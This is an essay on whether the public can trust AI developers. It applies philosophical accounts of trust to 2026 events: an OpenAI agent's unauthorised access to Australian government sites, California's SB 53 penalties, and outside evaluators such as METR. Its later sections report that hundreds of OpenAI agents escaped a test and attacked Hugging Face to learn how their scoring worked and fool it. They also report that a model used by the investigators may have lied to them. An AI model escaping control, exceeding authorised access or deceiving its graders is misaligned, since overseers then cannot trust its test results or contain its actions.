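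Bennett replies that some groups do choose their words. He imagines a factory rumoured to be polluting a town's water. A worried resident could believe the company's public statements, study the evidence it files with the regulator, or test the waste water herself. Somebody at the company chooses the words of the statement and can choose them to mislead her, whereas nobody there sets the level of pollutants in order to tell her something. She therefore needs the company to be trustworthy only if she takes it at its word.

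Services Australia could learn about the breach in the same ways. It had the assurances in OpenAI's email, the supporting evidence the company offered, and its own forensic investigation. When the assurance about credentials proved wrong, it made sense to ask whether OpenAI had been careless or evasive, which would make no sense to ask about a faulty thermometer. Bennett seems to be right about this. A manager who signs a letter her assistant drafted is answerable for what it says, and so is a company that reviews and sends a message, whatever wrote the first version.

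Hawley could answer that the people who reviewed the email are the ones who stand behind it, but readers of a company's statement usually don't know who those people are. Bennett notes that confidence in an institution can survive a complete change of staff. It can also fail when the staff are excellent, because a dysfunctional organisation may defeat their good intentions. That could easily have happened at OpenAI, where somebody had written the incident down by 12 August but news of it took another month to reach Australia.

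Hawley's other doubt was about the reactive attitudes. She thought that when people seem to resent a group, their resentment really belongs with some of its members or with wider social structures. Resentment over OpenAI's late report could have either target. Some person chose the public inbox. Australia also had no mandatory system for reporting AI incidents, so OpenAI was, in Kwon's words, "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions".

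Bennett concedes much of her point. He considers the anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, and finds two arguments that it wasn't really resentment of the company.

- According to some philosophers, resentment demands that the wrongdoer understand what he has done by feeling some of the pain he caused. A corporation feels nothing. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have replied that a company can have something that does the job of guilt without the feeling.
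- Resentment takes an injury personally. BP's negligence might have come from incompetence, internal dysfunction or a wish to save money, and none of these is a slight against the people who were angry.

He leaves the question open but puts the burden of proof on those who think companies are proper objects of resentment.

The second argument looks weaker than he allows. Strawson held that people resent indifference as well as malice. A pedestrian hit by a drunk driver may resent him for giving no thought to who might be on the road, even though the driver had nothing against him. A company that saves money on safety can show the same disregard for people it has never heard of. OpenAI's month of silence might show that nobody there thought it mattered much what Australians knew, or only that engineers were treating the breach as an engineering job. Kwon's explanation is compatible with either.

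Although Bennett concedes so much about resentment, he thinks people can trust companies. He says people who lack confidence in drug firms' commitments might not trust them, but might still rely on them to develop a vaccine quickly because the firms want the profit. He starts from Hawley's own commitment account but adds a condition about motive. In his view, to trust is to be confident that the other party will act because of its commitment. He adds the condition because of cases like the friend who promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, and turns up only because she made the same promise to someone else. You could have relied on her to be there, but her arrival is no evidence that she is trustworthy.

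A company can meet that standard without having feelings, because it only has to be able to take on commitments, act on them, and respond when others give it reasons. Any company that signs contracts takes on commitments. OpenAI also seems able to respond to reasons, since after the criticism it began notifying affected organisations before it fully understood what had happened.

If resentment of companies is misplaced, Australians might have trusted OpenAI, learned that it didn't deserve their trust, and had nobody to resent except some unnamed employees. Bennett can accept that result, since he doesn't define trust in terms of resentment. But people who think the possibility of betrayal separates trust from reliance will feel that he still uses the word "trust" without the part of it they cared about.

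### Anger at the banks

Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, approach the dispute by asking how people actually respond to companies. They begin with a survey of 1,034 American households that Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales designed in 2008, during the financial crisis. On a scale from 1 ("I do not trust at all") to 5 ("I trust completely"), banks scored 2.95 and bankers 2.60. If trusting a bank meant only trusting its bankers, the scores should have been about the same.

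Hawley's defenders could reply that people may have meant "trust" in the full sense only when they thought about bankers, and meant mere reliance when they thought about banks. An American with an insured deposit had good reason to expect her money back, whatever she thought of the people running the bank. To answer this, Pouryousefi and Tallant looked for signs of anger, which mere reliance should not produce.

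They found them in a 2012 study of British attitudes by Roger Bennett (not the philosopher) and Rita Kottasz, in which 1,066 people rated four statements about the banks' behaviour in the crisis from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Two of the statements denied any anger or annoyance, so the researchers reversed their scores. Another was that thinking about the banks made the person "feel like screaming at someone or banging on an object", and the last was that the person felt about to blow up. All four statements were about "the banks", and none mentioned individual bankers. The overall score was 3.67.

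That is above the midpoint of 3, so people were somewhat angry, but the figure is less dramatic than the wording of the statements. Someone who strongly rejects both denials (two 5s) and disagrees with both heated statements (two 2s) averages 3.5, and she might be no more than very annoyed. People can be annoyed without feeling resentment, as they often are with traffic. The respondents in this survey were also British, whereas those whose use of "trust" needed explaining were American.

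A bigger problem is that Hawley never denied that people get angry with companies. She thought their anger was misdirected if they took it to be about the company itself. Pouryousefi and Tallant largely accept this point. Tallant describes a child who is tricked into thinking her blackboard sends her messages. She comes to trust it and will feel betrayed if it misleads her, although a blackboard can't betray anyone. Australians who resent OpenAI could be making a subtler version of the same mistake.

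The data still give some reason to doubt Hawley's claim that we would lose little by dropping the idea of trust in groups. The loss looks greater if ordinary people regularly distinguish an institution from the people in it. Pouryousefi and Tallant also suggest, tentatively, that lasting institutions with their own roles and norms may be fit to be trusted in a way that a handful of people pushing a boulder up a hill are not. OpenAI would be such an institution. But survey answers can't establish what institutions are like, so this suggestion needs a separate argument.

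### The apology

OpenAI behaved as though it could owe people something. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", that the company should have handled its response better, and that it is sorry. Kwon also began his evidence with an apology, but he said that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Unauthorised access lacks the owner's permission, whereas access that was "not directed" departs from the developer's instructions. The published apology is better because in it OpenAI admits that the permission was Australia's to give. Kwon did add that the access "should not have happened".

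Hawley wrote in 2014 that if I trust you with a precious vase and you carelessly break it, I may demand an apology. I can't demand one from a shelf that collapses under the vase. By apologising for the late report, OpenAI put itself in the position of the person who broke the vase. Kwon admitted at the hearing that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

But an apology doesn't show that anyone had trusted the company. The driver who scraped the parked car owes its owner an apology too. As long as OpenAI had an obligation to tell Australians about the breach, its apology would make sense even if they had merely relied on the company or had never thought about it. The promise to "rebuild trust with the Australian people" goes further. Taken literally, it implies that Australians had trusted OpenAI and that OpenAI let them down, which is a more flattering picture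 of their earlier relationship than the survey suggests. But companies use that phrase loosely, and OpenAI may only have meant its reputation.

Kwon also offered the excuse that, because of "the novelty of this situation", the company had needed to learn that "it is better to inform even with partial information". In Strawson's terms, he was asking his listeners to attribute the late report to inexperience instead of the disregard they had seen in it. The excuse is partly fair, since the incident was the first of its kind in Australia, but notifying people of data breaches was not new there. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a series of Australian companies that have reported breaches since 2022, when the telephone company Optus disclosed one affecting 9.5 million customers.

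It is less clear who was apologising. Kwon said "we", but on Hawley's view there is no "we" beyond the people who work at OpenAI, so he could only regret his own part in the affair or say he was sorry about what his colleagues did. That view seems too strict, since an ambassador can apologise for her country, and her successor can't disown the apology by saying that he never made it. Kwon also announced that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, go back through its agents' tests as far as November 2025, and monitor models more closely during training, which no employee could have promised on his own account.

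Altman declined to appear. If the apology was the company's, anyone with the authority to speak for it could give it, and Kwon had that authority. Australians who minded Altman's absence probably wanted a particular person to be sorry, which lends some support to Hawley's view.

Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Although he can say that for the government, whose files they were, he can't give up the resentment of the woman in Melbourne on her behalf.

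OpenAI had commercial reasons to apologise, since it is involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney. Someone who only wants to rely on the company needn't mind this, because a business that wants Australia's goodwill has a strong motive to report the next incident promptly. OpenAI seems to be trying to do so. It has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on looking for more. In the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. The insurer who prices policies from system cards would find that encouraging. But the woman in Melbourne wants to know whether anyone at OpenAI cared that she hadn't been told, and she can't learn much about that from a prompt report sent while parliament was preparing its questions.

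## California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

Since 1 January 2026, California law has prohibited frontier AI developers from lying about catastrophic risk, and large developers can be penalised for doing so. This gives readers of a system card a new reason to rely on it. If they can assume that the company fears a fine, they may not need to believe that it wishes them well.

### What the act forbids

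The law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025. AGORA's archive of AI laws has the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

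No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own safety framework. The ban extends beyond system cards, so a developer could violate it in a blog post or an interview.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's mistaken assurance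 about the Medicare credentials would probably fall outside the ban, because the harm from the breach was far below those thresholds.

The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects a company that tests carefully but misses a dangerous ability. It does not protect a company that sincerely believes its model is harmless but has hardly tested it, because that company meets only the first condition. Good faith and reasonableness resemble the willingness and competence that make someone trustworthy. The father at the swimming pool acted in good faith, but a court might doubt that he acted reasonably.

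The act penalizes only large developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation depending on severity. Only California's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance under the act, so someone who believed a false system card could not use the act to sue the company. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while considering the bill.

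No court appears to have imposed a penalty under the act yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and that the group saw no sign of them when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous".

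The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face around the end of September and sued the company over it on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's allegation that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The newspaper describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, which come from older and broader law. SB 53 leaves such laws in force, so a dishonest developer could face more than a $1 million penalty.

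### The shopkeeper's two motives

Baier's shopkeeper guards against poisoned food to protect his profits, and he may also wish his customers well. On an ordinary day both motives lead him to do the same thing, so his customers can't tell which one keeps the food safe. They would find out if keeping it safe meant throwing away a week's stock because of a suspicion only he had.

SB 53 gives an AI developer another motive to be accurate about catastrophic risk. When its system card is accurate, the reader can't easily tell whether the developer acted from good will, commercial interest or fear of enforcement by the attorney general. On Baier's account, whether the reader's confidence is well placed as trust depends on which motive it was. Other accounts are less strict about motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Margaret Urban Walker's view that a person can be trustworthy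 while acting from "fear of penalties for poor performance", provided she acts as she should. Hawley, too, asks only whether people meet their commitments. On both accounts, the law could help the reader to trust, because it gives the developer a definite duty to be honest about catastrophic risk, even if the developer never offered to be.

Hardin's theory of encapsulated interest bases trust on the trusted party's wish to keep a relationship going. He sums it up as "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests" in a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which the research project InterPARES Trust reproduces. For example, a mechanic who has serviced a taxi firm's cars for years may not like the owner, but he fixes the brakes properly because he wants the work next year. Hardin would say that the owner trusts him.

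A bank that renews its contract with an AI developer every year is in much the same position as the taxi firm. The woman with the system card has never bought anything from the developer, so it has no relationship with her to preserve. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, accepts that nobody can have vast numbers of such relationships, so encapsulated interest "cannot regulate our interactions with everyone". His theory may explain why a developer is honest with its best customers, but it does much less to explain why the developer should be honest with the public, unless those customers happen to want the same information.

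Hardin would not count fear of a fine as a ground for trust either. He thinks it pointless to speak of trust when someone obeys us at gunpoint, because there is hardly any risk that the person will refuse. Cook reports in *Trust in Society* that Hardin also separates trust from regulatory control. On his view, a reader who counts on the attorney general is relying on regulation.

Critics doubt that encapsulated interest amounts to trust even where it applies. The encyclopedia gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he likes having them around to daydream about. He wants the relationship to last and looks after most of their interests, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified without putting the relationship at risk, as long as they don't know. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed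 them. A developer could similarly take great care over what the bank was likely to notice and very little over the rest. The objection seems right about trustworthiness, but encapsulated interest can still be a good reason to rely on someone, and for the bank it may be a better reason than the fine.

### What the fine is worth

Whether a profit-seeking company should fear the fine depends on how likely it is to have to pay. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers a lie in a system card, a 40% chance that the attorney general then sues under SB 53, and a 50% chance that the suit succeeds, since the company will claim it acted in good faith. The chance of a fine is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If the court imposes the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. These probabilities are guesses, so the table also shows higher ones. It compares a company that only just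 counts as large with one that takes in $20 billion a year.

| Chance of paying the maximum | Expected fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | $500,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.005% |

The larger company earns $1 million, the maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. If an honest system card delayed its new model by a week, and the delay cost it 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million. Lying would then be cheaper than telling the truth even if the company were certain to pay the maximum fine. For the smaller company, 1% of a week's revenue is about $96,000, roughly the expected fine at a 10% chance of paying. The penalty might therefore make a small developer hesitate but have almost no effect on the biggest ones, which can best afford to build the most capable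 models.

With a 10% chance of being fined, restoring the original $10 million maximum would raise the expected fine to $1 million, still well short of $3.8 million. The number of violations could matter more, and the act does not define how to count them. If a company repeated a lie in 50 places and a court counted each instance as a separate violation, the maximum would be $50 million and the expected fine $5 million, so the company would expect to lose money by lying.

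The chance of paying could also be higher than 10%. The act protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and it makes companies keep the unredacted versions of documents for five years. Bonta has called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority", according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. On the other hand, a misreported test result has no obvious victim to report it, and nobody outside the company would notice a wrong number in a table. By contrast, cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* notes his complaint that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was the first to notice the July attack.

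California also has financial reasons to be lenient with the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a projected surplus. Bonta sued despite these incentives, but a later attorney general might not.

The fine is thus a poor reason to believe a large developer, and its concern for its reputation is a better one. Suppose that exposure of a lie would cost the $20 billion company 1% of its customers' business for a year, or $200 million. Exposure doesn't require a successful lawsuit, so on the same guesses its probability is 50%, and the expected loss is $100 million, a thousand times the expected fine. The insurer who prices policies from system cards was therefore sensible to count on the company's fear of exposure. The act may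 help him mainly by making exposure more likely, through whistleblowers and investigations, and only slightly through the penalty.

Reputation also has gaps, because it protects the reader only if the people whose opinion matters to the company share her concerns. A firm that writes software with a model may keep using the model even after learning that the developer understated the risk of a biological attack. Investors want to know about anything that could ruin the company, but they can lose only what they invested, while the victims of a catastrophe could lose their lives. An investor who plans to sell his shares next year may even prefer that the danger stay hidden until he does.

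### Threats and concealment

Even if a large enough threat could keep a company honest, Baier would ask whether this was a decent way for the public and the company to deal with each other. Her test is whether the relationship could survive each side knowing what the other relies on, and she developed it from an example of an old-fashioned marriage.

The husband leaves the daily care of the children to his wife. He controls the money, and she risks poverty and the loss of her children if he catches her working against his wishes. As long as she has some sympathy for his aims, he can trust her and still keep an eye on her. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, his trust has become "mere reliance on his threat advantage". If she realises that he is counting on her fear, she will, if she has normal self-respect, start looking for ways to use her freedom to escape his power.

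The marriage can also depend on the wife's concealment. She may be quietly raising the children to reject everything her husband stands for, counting on him not to notice, in which case the arrangement lasts only as long as he remains ignorant. Baier concludes that something is "morally rotten" in a trust relationship that depends on successfully threatening the trusted party or on that party successfully covering up breaches of trust.

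If a developer learns that its readers are relying only on the fine, it might well have its lawyers write its system cards. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" is true even if the company barely looked. The ban on misleading statements covers some sentences like this, but a good lawyer can write ones that narrowly comply. The company may also decide to say less, because it can't be liable for what it never said. SB 53 limits this by requiring a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new model, though these summaries can be very short.

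This seems to fail Baier's test, but she accepts that fear has a proper place in some relationships. She thinks our trust that fellow citizens won't commit open crimes must involve some fear of the police, and would be less stable without it. A penalty for outright lies seems to create the same kind of fear. An honest shopkeeper has no reason to resent the law against selling poison, or to think less of customers who are glad it exists. The husband in Baier's example is also threatening someone weaker than he is, whereas the companies that face penalties under SB 53 are far more powerful than any of their readers.

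OpenAI does not seem to mind the threat. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, for instance by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Good will could explain the request, but so could self-interest, since a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

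A company that relies on concealment is harder to excuse. The act lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that blacked out an embarrassing result and called it a trade secret would be counting on readers not to question that claim. If they found out, they would also stop believing its reasons for other redactions.

Open secrecy is different because a reader who knows that information is missing, and roughly what kind, can accept the omission without being fooled. SB 53 requires a company to describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can. Large developers also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The relationship passes Baier's test if the company's stated reasons are its real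 ones, but the reader usually can't check that.

Baier worried that her test considered only two parties at a time, and this case involves at least three. A reader who relies on the fine also relies on the attorney general to investigate, to sue and to resist pressure from an industry that helps fund the state. Baier notes that even people who cooperate under coercion have to trust "the overseer with his whip to do his bit". The law shifts some of the woman's dependence from OpenAI's good will to Bonta's diligence.

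### Discretion and the need for trust

Baier also thinks that threats can't fully replace trust. The husband who relies only on fear would be wise to take away nearly all his wife's freedom in bringing up the children, because she could use it to undermine him without his noticing. As long as he leaves her any discretion, he has to trust her to some extent.

SB 53 leaves developers a lot of discretion. A large developer chooses its own tests and writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. It must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and report how far they were involved, but the act sets no minimum for their involvement. It can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could use such a change to withdraw a promise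 like Anthropic's pledge to pause. If the framework's original wording is vague, as OpenAI said its own was, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has broken it.

A developer's overall rating of a model's risk is also largely protected from the ban. If a dangerous ability appeared in 30% of trials and the system card listed 3%, the attorney general could show that the card was false. It would be much harder to show that a rating of "low" was false, because the word partly expresses a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A company that cared little about the public could set a lax standard for "low" and defend the result as reasonable.

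Raising the fine would not solve this problem. The expected fine is the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it, and that chance is close to zero when a company misuses its discretion skillfully. If the chance is one in a million, a $1 billion penalty amounts to an expected fine of only $1,000. Concern for reputation doesn't solve the problem either, because customers and investors can't punish misuse they never discover. This supports Baier's view. A reader can rely on the company's fear of exposure in matters that someone might expose, but in other matters she has to hope that the company cares about getting it right, whether for her sake or out of professional integrity.

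California could take away developers' discretion by setting the thresholds and writing the tests itself. But a developer usually knows more about its models than state officials do, just as Baier's plumber knows more about the job than the customer. Rigid official tests might miss dangers that the developer's own staff would have thought to look for. Independent checks could narrow the developer's discretion without removing it.

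The law can therefore partly replace trust when it comes to outright lies, provided that the chance of exposure is high enough. It can at most make trust more reasonable when it comes to what the company decides in private. The sociologist Carol Heimer, whose argument Cook summarises, thinks that safeguards based on distrust can have this effect. They limit what people stand to lose, so people can take small risks with one another and learn from the results. A buyer who pays a stranger through an escrow service doesn't trust him, but after ten honest sales she may be willing to do without the service.

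If the stranger was honest only because of the escrow, she will have learned less than she thinks. The same problem would arise if California's penalty were ruinous, since even a cynical developer would then tell the truth about anything it might be caught lying about. Because the penalty is small, a large developer's honesty is better evidence of its character. If it publishes a finding that delays a release and costs it $50 million, it is probably not doing so to avoid a $1 million fine. It may still be protecting its reputation, but that explanation is also weaker if it could have hidden the finding without anyone outside ever knowing. In that case, the woman with the system card has some reason to think that the people who wrote it care whether she knows the truth.

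## Outside investigators and embedded evaluators

Fear of exposure keeps a company honest only about things that somebody might expose. Outsiders with access to its records can expose more, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both let some outsiders in. METR, the nonprofit that had tested Anthropic's models, helped investigate an accident at OpenAI in the summer and put a team inside Anthropic in October. People who believe the companies because METR has examined them may no longer need to trust the companies, or they may be trusting METR instead.

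### The Hugging Face investigation

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the two groups would publish the terms of their work along with their findings, and they published both four weeks later. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually frank in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* about what they could not find out.

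The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which also chose the dates the investigation would cover. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators were not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage went or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They also could not look into how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had called for investigations into such causes weeks before, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

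The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited them back twice because the data had gaps, and they revised their report substantially each time. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not question the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

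Three people could not read all those transcripts in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors they did not catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. A reader who accepts their findings is therefore trusting investigators who relied a good deal on what a model built by OpenAI told them.

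The investigators still learned things the public had not known. The Decoder had reported in July, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded that the roughly 700 agents in the attack mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. This matters for safety because an AI that tries to deceive whoever grades it is harder to test than one that looks up the answers.

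Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the investigators' 91 pages with the 37-page report OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI covered the whole sequence of events. It admitted that it did not learn of the breach until about a week later, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, which Wijk and colleagues describe in general terms.

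Broadly, the outside investigators studied the agents, while OpenAI studied its own conduct. The two reports do little to confirm each other. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI wrote that their assessment had informed its own analysis. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face published an account based on its own systems, which OpenAI did not control. But anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI had been careless depends mostly on OpenAI. Its admissions are easy to believe because they are embarrassing, but the public can't tell whether they are complete.

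OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the outsiders' report. The investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. One of these concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time. Another thought it much better than having only the company's account, which could be true even if the investigation was not independent.

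### Evaluators with desks

In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Much of this was off limits in the OpenAI investigation. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan at once, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

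The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had backed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

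Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement that gives METR much more freedom than it had at OpenAI.

| | Investigation at OpenAI | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three, for six days | Six, on a continuing basis |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions about one incident | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
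| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with staff | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have |
| Off limits | The main model involved; direct access to OpenAI's systems | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories |

Anthropic withholds the design of its models, or architecture, from evaluators because it fears leaks and because evaluators may also work for its rivals. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. This may be a reasonable compromise, but one person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk.

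Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This right is valuable because it lets METR warn readers when to be suspicious, as it did about its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. A reader who hears that outside experts have reviewed a risk assessment should therefore ask whether those experts could have published a negative review without the developer's approval.

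Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside big banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should cover embedded evaluators. That would make the parallel closer, particularly if someone other than the company chose the evaluators.

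In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi called the original pledge excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies had intellectual property to hide. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms as detailed as Anthropic's.

### Trusting someone you check on

Some philosophers think that monitoring and trust exclude each other, because trusting someone means leaving them discretion, and watching every step takes it away. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2019), Mariarosaria Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi treat trust as delegating a task without controlling how it is done. They recommend relying on AI in cybersecurity while keeping some control over it, instead of trusting it. By the same reasoning, a public that sends evaluators into Anthropic has replaced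 trust in the company with supervision.

This seems right about any single claim that someone has fully checked. If METR reruns a test and gets the same result, nobody needs to trust Anthropic about that result. But asking for a check does not always express distrust. Nurses count the sponges before a surgeon closes a wound because anyone can lose track of one. The surgeon can insist on the count and still be completely confident that everyone in the room wants the patient to live. Similarly, a reader could welcome METR's checks as a guard against honest mistakes while trusting Anthropic not to deceive her.

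The evaluators also leave a lot unchecked. Six people can't attend every meeting, and they learn much of what they know from employees, who choose what to mention. Anyone relying on their work still has to hope that employees volunteer awkward facts. Anthropic says it encourages employees to treat the METR team like colleagues, which could help, but the evaluators can't easily tell when someone is holding something back.

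Baier wrote that to trust is to delay the accounting for a while, which implies the accounting can come eventually. An investigation after an accident fits this description quite well. Embedded evaluators, who are present during the work, are more like the spies in her lectures, whose reports meant a wife did not have to trust her husband. However, Anthropic is letting the evaluators in voluntarily, which could itself be a reason to trust it.

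The philosopher Onora O'Neill would say that whom the public trusts matters more than how much it trusts. *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, argues that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry. In a 2013 talk, *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, she criticised the common aim of rebuilding trust. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust, and more would have made things worse. She thinks we should try to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. For example, she would trust a certain teacher to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

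O'Neill's advice suits the survey results. A developer that raised the public's confidence by ten points through advertising would not have helped anyone. It would do better to give people evidence they can use to judge it, even if some then judged it badly. O'Neill thinks one good way to do this is to make yourself vulnerable to the other party, as a shop does when it takes back socks its customers don't want. Anthropic made itself vulnerable when it gave up its veto over METR's findings. OpenAI took less risk in August, because it chose the period and could redact anything that was not already public.

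### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safety claim is misleading. An evaluator examines the claim and reports no problem. How much safer should she feel?

The chance that a claim is misleading despite a clean report depends on the evaluator's catch rate, the share of misleading claims it would flag. For simplicity, suppose it never flags a sound claim. Out of 100 claims like this one, 80 are sound and 20 are misleading. An evaluator that catches 70% of the misleading ones flags 14 and misses 6. It therefore gives clean reports to 86 claims, 6 of them misleading, so the chance is 6/86, or about 7%. If it catches only 20%, it misses 16, and the chance is 16/96, or about 17%.

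| Catch rate | Misleading claims it misses | Claims it clears | Chance that a cleared claim misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 20% | 16 | 96 | 17% |
| 70% | 6 | 86 | 7% |
| 95% | 1 | 81 | 1% |

The woman sees the same clean report in every row. When it comes from an evaluator with a low catch rate, it gives her almost no information, though she may well feel reassured.

To flag a misleading claim, an evaluator has to notice it and say so publicly. An expert team might notice 80% of misleading claims. If it reported publicly on seven of every eight it noticed, it would flag 70% of all misleading claims. If redactions or worry about losing access reduced that to one in four, it would flag only 20%. The terms of publication can therefore matter as much as the evaluators' skill, so it was worth fighting over editorial control.

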